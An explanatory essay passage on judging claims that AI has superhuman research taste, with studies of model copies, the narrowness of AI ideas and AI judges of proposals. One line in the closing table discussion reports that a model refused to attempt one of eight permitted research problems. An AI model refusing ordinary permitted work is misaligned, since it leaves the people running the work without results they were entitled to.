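Evans and colleagues question whether "human scale" means anything definite. They hold that intelligence has many dimensions, so it is not a single quantity that can be above or below the human level. In their account, earlier leaps in intelligence came from larger social units, without any improvement in the individual brain. They consider the Sumerian system of grain accounts more intelligent than the scribe who kept them, because the scribe did not understand what the accounts did for the economy.

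These arguments work well against the idea that one machine slightly better than one scientist would outpace science, but the comparison with one scientist is still meaningful. A company can learn something useful if an AI predicts experimental results better than the company's best researcher, even if both draw on other people's work. Using the whole field as the baseline would also oddly imply that no scientist in history had human-level taste.

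The arguments also assume that an AI joins science as a single newcomer. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares reject this assumption in *Wouldn't AI need to grow into a whole civilization before it could be dangerous?*, a page on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Training a new scientist takes decades, but a company can copy a trained AI in minutes. They estimate that about 200,000 copies of OpenAI's GPT-5 were running at any one time in August 2025, which they compare to a small nation. If people succeed because there are many of them and they share discoveries, AI systems could have the same advantages.

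Yudkowsky and Soares don't put much weight on the comparison. They note that the copies weren't all working together, and they doubt that one copy will ever be much like one person. They are mainly concerned with whether AI could overpower humanity, which they think might not require anything like a civilisation. For research taste, the useful question is how much 200,000 copies add to the judgment of one.

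### What do more copies add?

Identical copies may add little as judges, because they tend to make the same mistakes. If their errors had a correlation of 0.6, the average of all 200,000 judgments would be only as accurate as the average from about 1.7 independent judges. Copies can still help if they think of different experiments to run, since an experiment gives new information whoever proposes it.

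*rTaste* (Kanke, 2026) compared AI models working alone with teams of four copies of the same model. Six models each read seven recent papers on language technology and proposed five cheap experiments per paper to show whether a direction was worth pursuing. In the team version, two copies drafted proposals separately, a third criticised them, and a fourth chose and revised the final five. Other AI systems then ran the experiments and judged the proposals.

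Single researchers averaged 2.0 sound, valuable and new experiments out of five, and teams averaged 2.7. The difference varied so much between papers that it could have been chance. Teams also cost more, at about $24 per set of proposals compared with $15, so they produced slightly fewer good experiments per dollar. The two smallest models seemed to gain most from teamwork. GPT-6 Luna went from 0.7 to 2.0 good experiments, while Claude Opus 5.5 went from 3.3 to 3.1.

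This is a limited test of what a large AI community could do. The teams had only one round of criticism, and the copies that criticised and chose the proposals couldn't search the literature or read the code. The result probably wouldn't surprise Evans and colleagues. They also expect AI systems to copy themselves and divide up work, but they think effective groups need specialised roles and organised disagreement, and a few copies with one round of comments have little of either.

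Using a mixture of models may not solve the problem, because different models can also propose the same experiments. For one paper, about generating text faster with language models, Kanke gave the task to four larger models from two companies, each working alone and as a team. All eight sets of proposals began with the same check of an argument in the paper's appendix. Across the study, 44 per cent of proposals matched a list of obvious follow-ups that the models had written from the papers alone, and only about 5 per cent opened a new direction. Kanke didn't ask people for proposals, so human researchers might have converged on the same experiments too.

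### Are AI ideas narrower than human ones?

Chen, Zhao and Cohan (2026) compared AI ideas with human ones in *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas*. They began with 11,683 published papers from machine learning and the natural sciences. For each paper, they identified four to eight earlier papers that had probably inspired it, gave these to nine models, and asked each model for a new idea. GPT-5.4-mini, also one of the nine, then sorted all the ideas by the kind of gap they addressed, such as a contradiction, missing evidence or two literatures that nobody had connected.

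Connecting separate literatures was the motive for 12 per cent of the human ideas and 47 to 64 per cent of the AI ideas, depending on the model. Chen and colleagues measured variety with normalised entropy, which is 1 when all seven kinds of gap are equally common and 0 when only one occurs. The human papers scored 0.926 and the models 0.550 to 0.758. Raising 7 to these powers shows that the human ideas were as varied as if they had been spread evenly over about six kinds of gap, and the AI ideas as if spread over three or four.

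Some of this difference probably comes from the instructions, which told the models to look for gaps across the papers provided and so encouraged ideas that connect those papers. The human baseline also consists of thousands of researchers, while each set of AI ideas comes from one model. If one scientist wrote 11,683 proposals, those proposals might be just as repetitive. The study is good evidence that one model can't replace a whole community as a source of ideas, but it doesn't show that a model is narrower than a person.

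Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, gave 26 AI systems the research problems from recent preprints in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science, and asked for hypotheses. Ordinary chat models proposed very similar hypotheses. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, proposed more varied ones and differed more from one another. Narrowness may therefore be a weakness of some AI systems, and one that better training can reduce.

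Even the reasoning models remained narrow in one way. Every system was less likely than the human authors to propose a null hypothesis, meaning that two things are unrelated or that a treatment has no effect. Bao and colleagues suggest that the systems learned this from the literature, where scientists publish positive results far more often than negative ones. If so, a thousand copies would share this bias, and a field that relied on them would seldom ask whether a popular effect exists.

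In a larger study, *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus*, Hao, Xu and colleagues (2024) examined 41.3 million papers in the natural sciences and identified about 311,000 that used AI. Researchers who used AI published three times as many papers a year as those who did not, and received nearly five times as many citations. But the AI papers covered a 4.6 per cent narrower range of topics. Hao and colleagues measured this by using a language model to place each paper in a space where similar papers are close together, then comparing how widely samples of AI and non-AI papers spread out.

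Papers that used AI also led to 22 per cent less interaction among the scientists who followed them up. The University of Chicago's summary of the study, *The Thrill of Surprise*, calls the result "lonely crowds", in which many researchers work on the same popular problem without building on one another's work. Hao and colleagues found that AI use was concentrated in areas with plenty of data, and that this helped explain the narrowing.

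The study is weak evidence about the taste of current AI systems, because most of the papers used older techniques such as image classifiers, and people chose the problems. The comparison also can't show that AI caused the narrowing, because papers that share any method, such as electron microscopy, might cover less ground than all other papers combined. But the study shows why success for individuals is poor evidence of success for a field. A scientist who publishes three times as much with an AI system has become more productive, but the field may still have explored less.

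### Replacing a researcher

An AI company that wants a system to choose its experiments should compare it with whoever would otherwise do the job, usually a typical researcher in the company, who would probably have AI help. Jaffe and Sherburn's experts had no AI help designing experiments, so beating them doesn't show that Opus 5.5 could replace a researcher who does. A system with slightly worse taste than a person could still be the better choice if it costs a thirtieth as much and the experiments are cheap.

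Companies do not seem to have made this replacement yet. Kanke cites a 2026 risk assessment of agents inside four leading AI companies by METR, a group that evaluates AI systems. METR found no evidence that any of the companies relied on agents to set research agendas or make budget decisions.

The top researcher is a better baseline for a company that wants AI to set its whole direction, because the company's best people probably do that now. This baseline is also useful to forecasters if they can say who the top researcher is and how much influence that person has.

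### Replacing a review panel

A funder or journal that wants AI to judge proposals should compare it with a panel that sees the same material and has time to discuss it. The test should also include difficult cases, because a funder needs a panel most when experts disagree. Anthropic instead built its test of research proposals around cases where researchers agreed, because the right answer was otherwise unclear.

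Bao and colleagues' study shows how hard a fair comparison is. They asked scientists to rate hypotheses that an AI had written from the scientists' own papers, then trained a model on the ratings. In 69 per cent of biology comparisons, the model picked the hypothesis that the scientist considered more novel. Bao and colleagues compare this with the 61 per cent of cases in which two conference reviewers agree on which of two submissions is better. The model's score is higher, but the reviewers were judging different material in other fields. The scientists also preferred ideas that resembled their own, so a model can score well by learning that preference.

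Even if an AI judge fairly outperforms one panel, that doesn't show that a field should replace all its panels with that judge. Suppose each panel rejects a certain kind of unusual but excellent proposal 80 per cent of the time. If a scientist submits such a proposal to five independent panels, the chance that at least one accepts it is 67 per cent (1 − 0.8⁵). Now suppose all five funders use the same AI judge, which rejects only 70 per cent of such proposals but always gives the same proposal the same verdict. The judge is better than any one of the panels, but the proposal's chance of acceptance falls to 30 per cent. A field can benefit from judges who disagree, for the same reason that Kitcher's chemists do better when some of them try the less promising method.

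### Outpacing a field

A claim that AI has better taste than a field needs a much larger test. The AI systems and the field should start from the same literature on the same date, and the comparison should cover everything they produce over a year or more, including failures. The date matters because scientists are adopting AI quickly. A field in 2026 already includes people who use these systems, so a purely human baseline has to come from before they started using them.

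A comment on *LLMs don't have superhuman research taste* proposes a small version of such a test. The tester takes a model whose training ended just after the publication of DiffPure, a technique for defending AI systems against attack, and asks the model how best to defeat DiffPure. An evaluator then compares the model's proposals with DiffAttack, the attack that later worked. People from another subfield who don't know the answer could take the same test. This would provide the human score that TastyBench lacked, and an attack that worked is closer to a research outcome than a citation count is. But the test would still penalise someone who proposed a different attack that would have worked better.

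A field-level claim should also report how varied the AI's work was. A system could find a better solution than the field did on every problem it tried but leave most problems untouched, and people would still be needed to explore those.

### What a claim should state

A reader needs to know the task, the type of label, how many people took part, what tools and time they had, and how many copies of the AI were running. Jaffe and Sherburn give nearly all of this, so their result is a useful example to follow.

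| Detail | Jaffe and Sherburn's test |
|---|---|
| Task | Designing and interpreting experiments on eight fixed AI research problems with quick feedback |
| Label | Outcome: computing time needed to reach a given score |
| People | 24 experts, at least two per problem, with only the best attempt counted |
| Tools and time | One chip for up to 40 hours of use within 120 hours, an AI system to write the code, and 4 to 16 hours of paid reading beforehand |
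| AI copies | One copy choosing the experiments in each run, with results averaged over six runs per problem |

A careful headline would be that, on seven problems, one copy of Opus 5.5 needed less than half as much computing time as the best of a few experts working without AI advice. The model refused to attempt the eighth problem. "AI has superhuman research taste" leaves out all of these conditions.

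A claim of superhuman research taste should also state its unit of measurement. Since December 2025, the leading models' advantage in computing time has doubled about every three months. Their final scores relative to the experts', regardless of how much computing time they used, have doubled only every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration. Both trends come from the same runs and experts, so a forecaster who reports only one could change the apparent rate of progress by a factor of nearly five.
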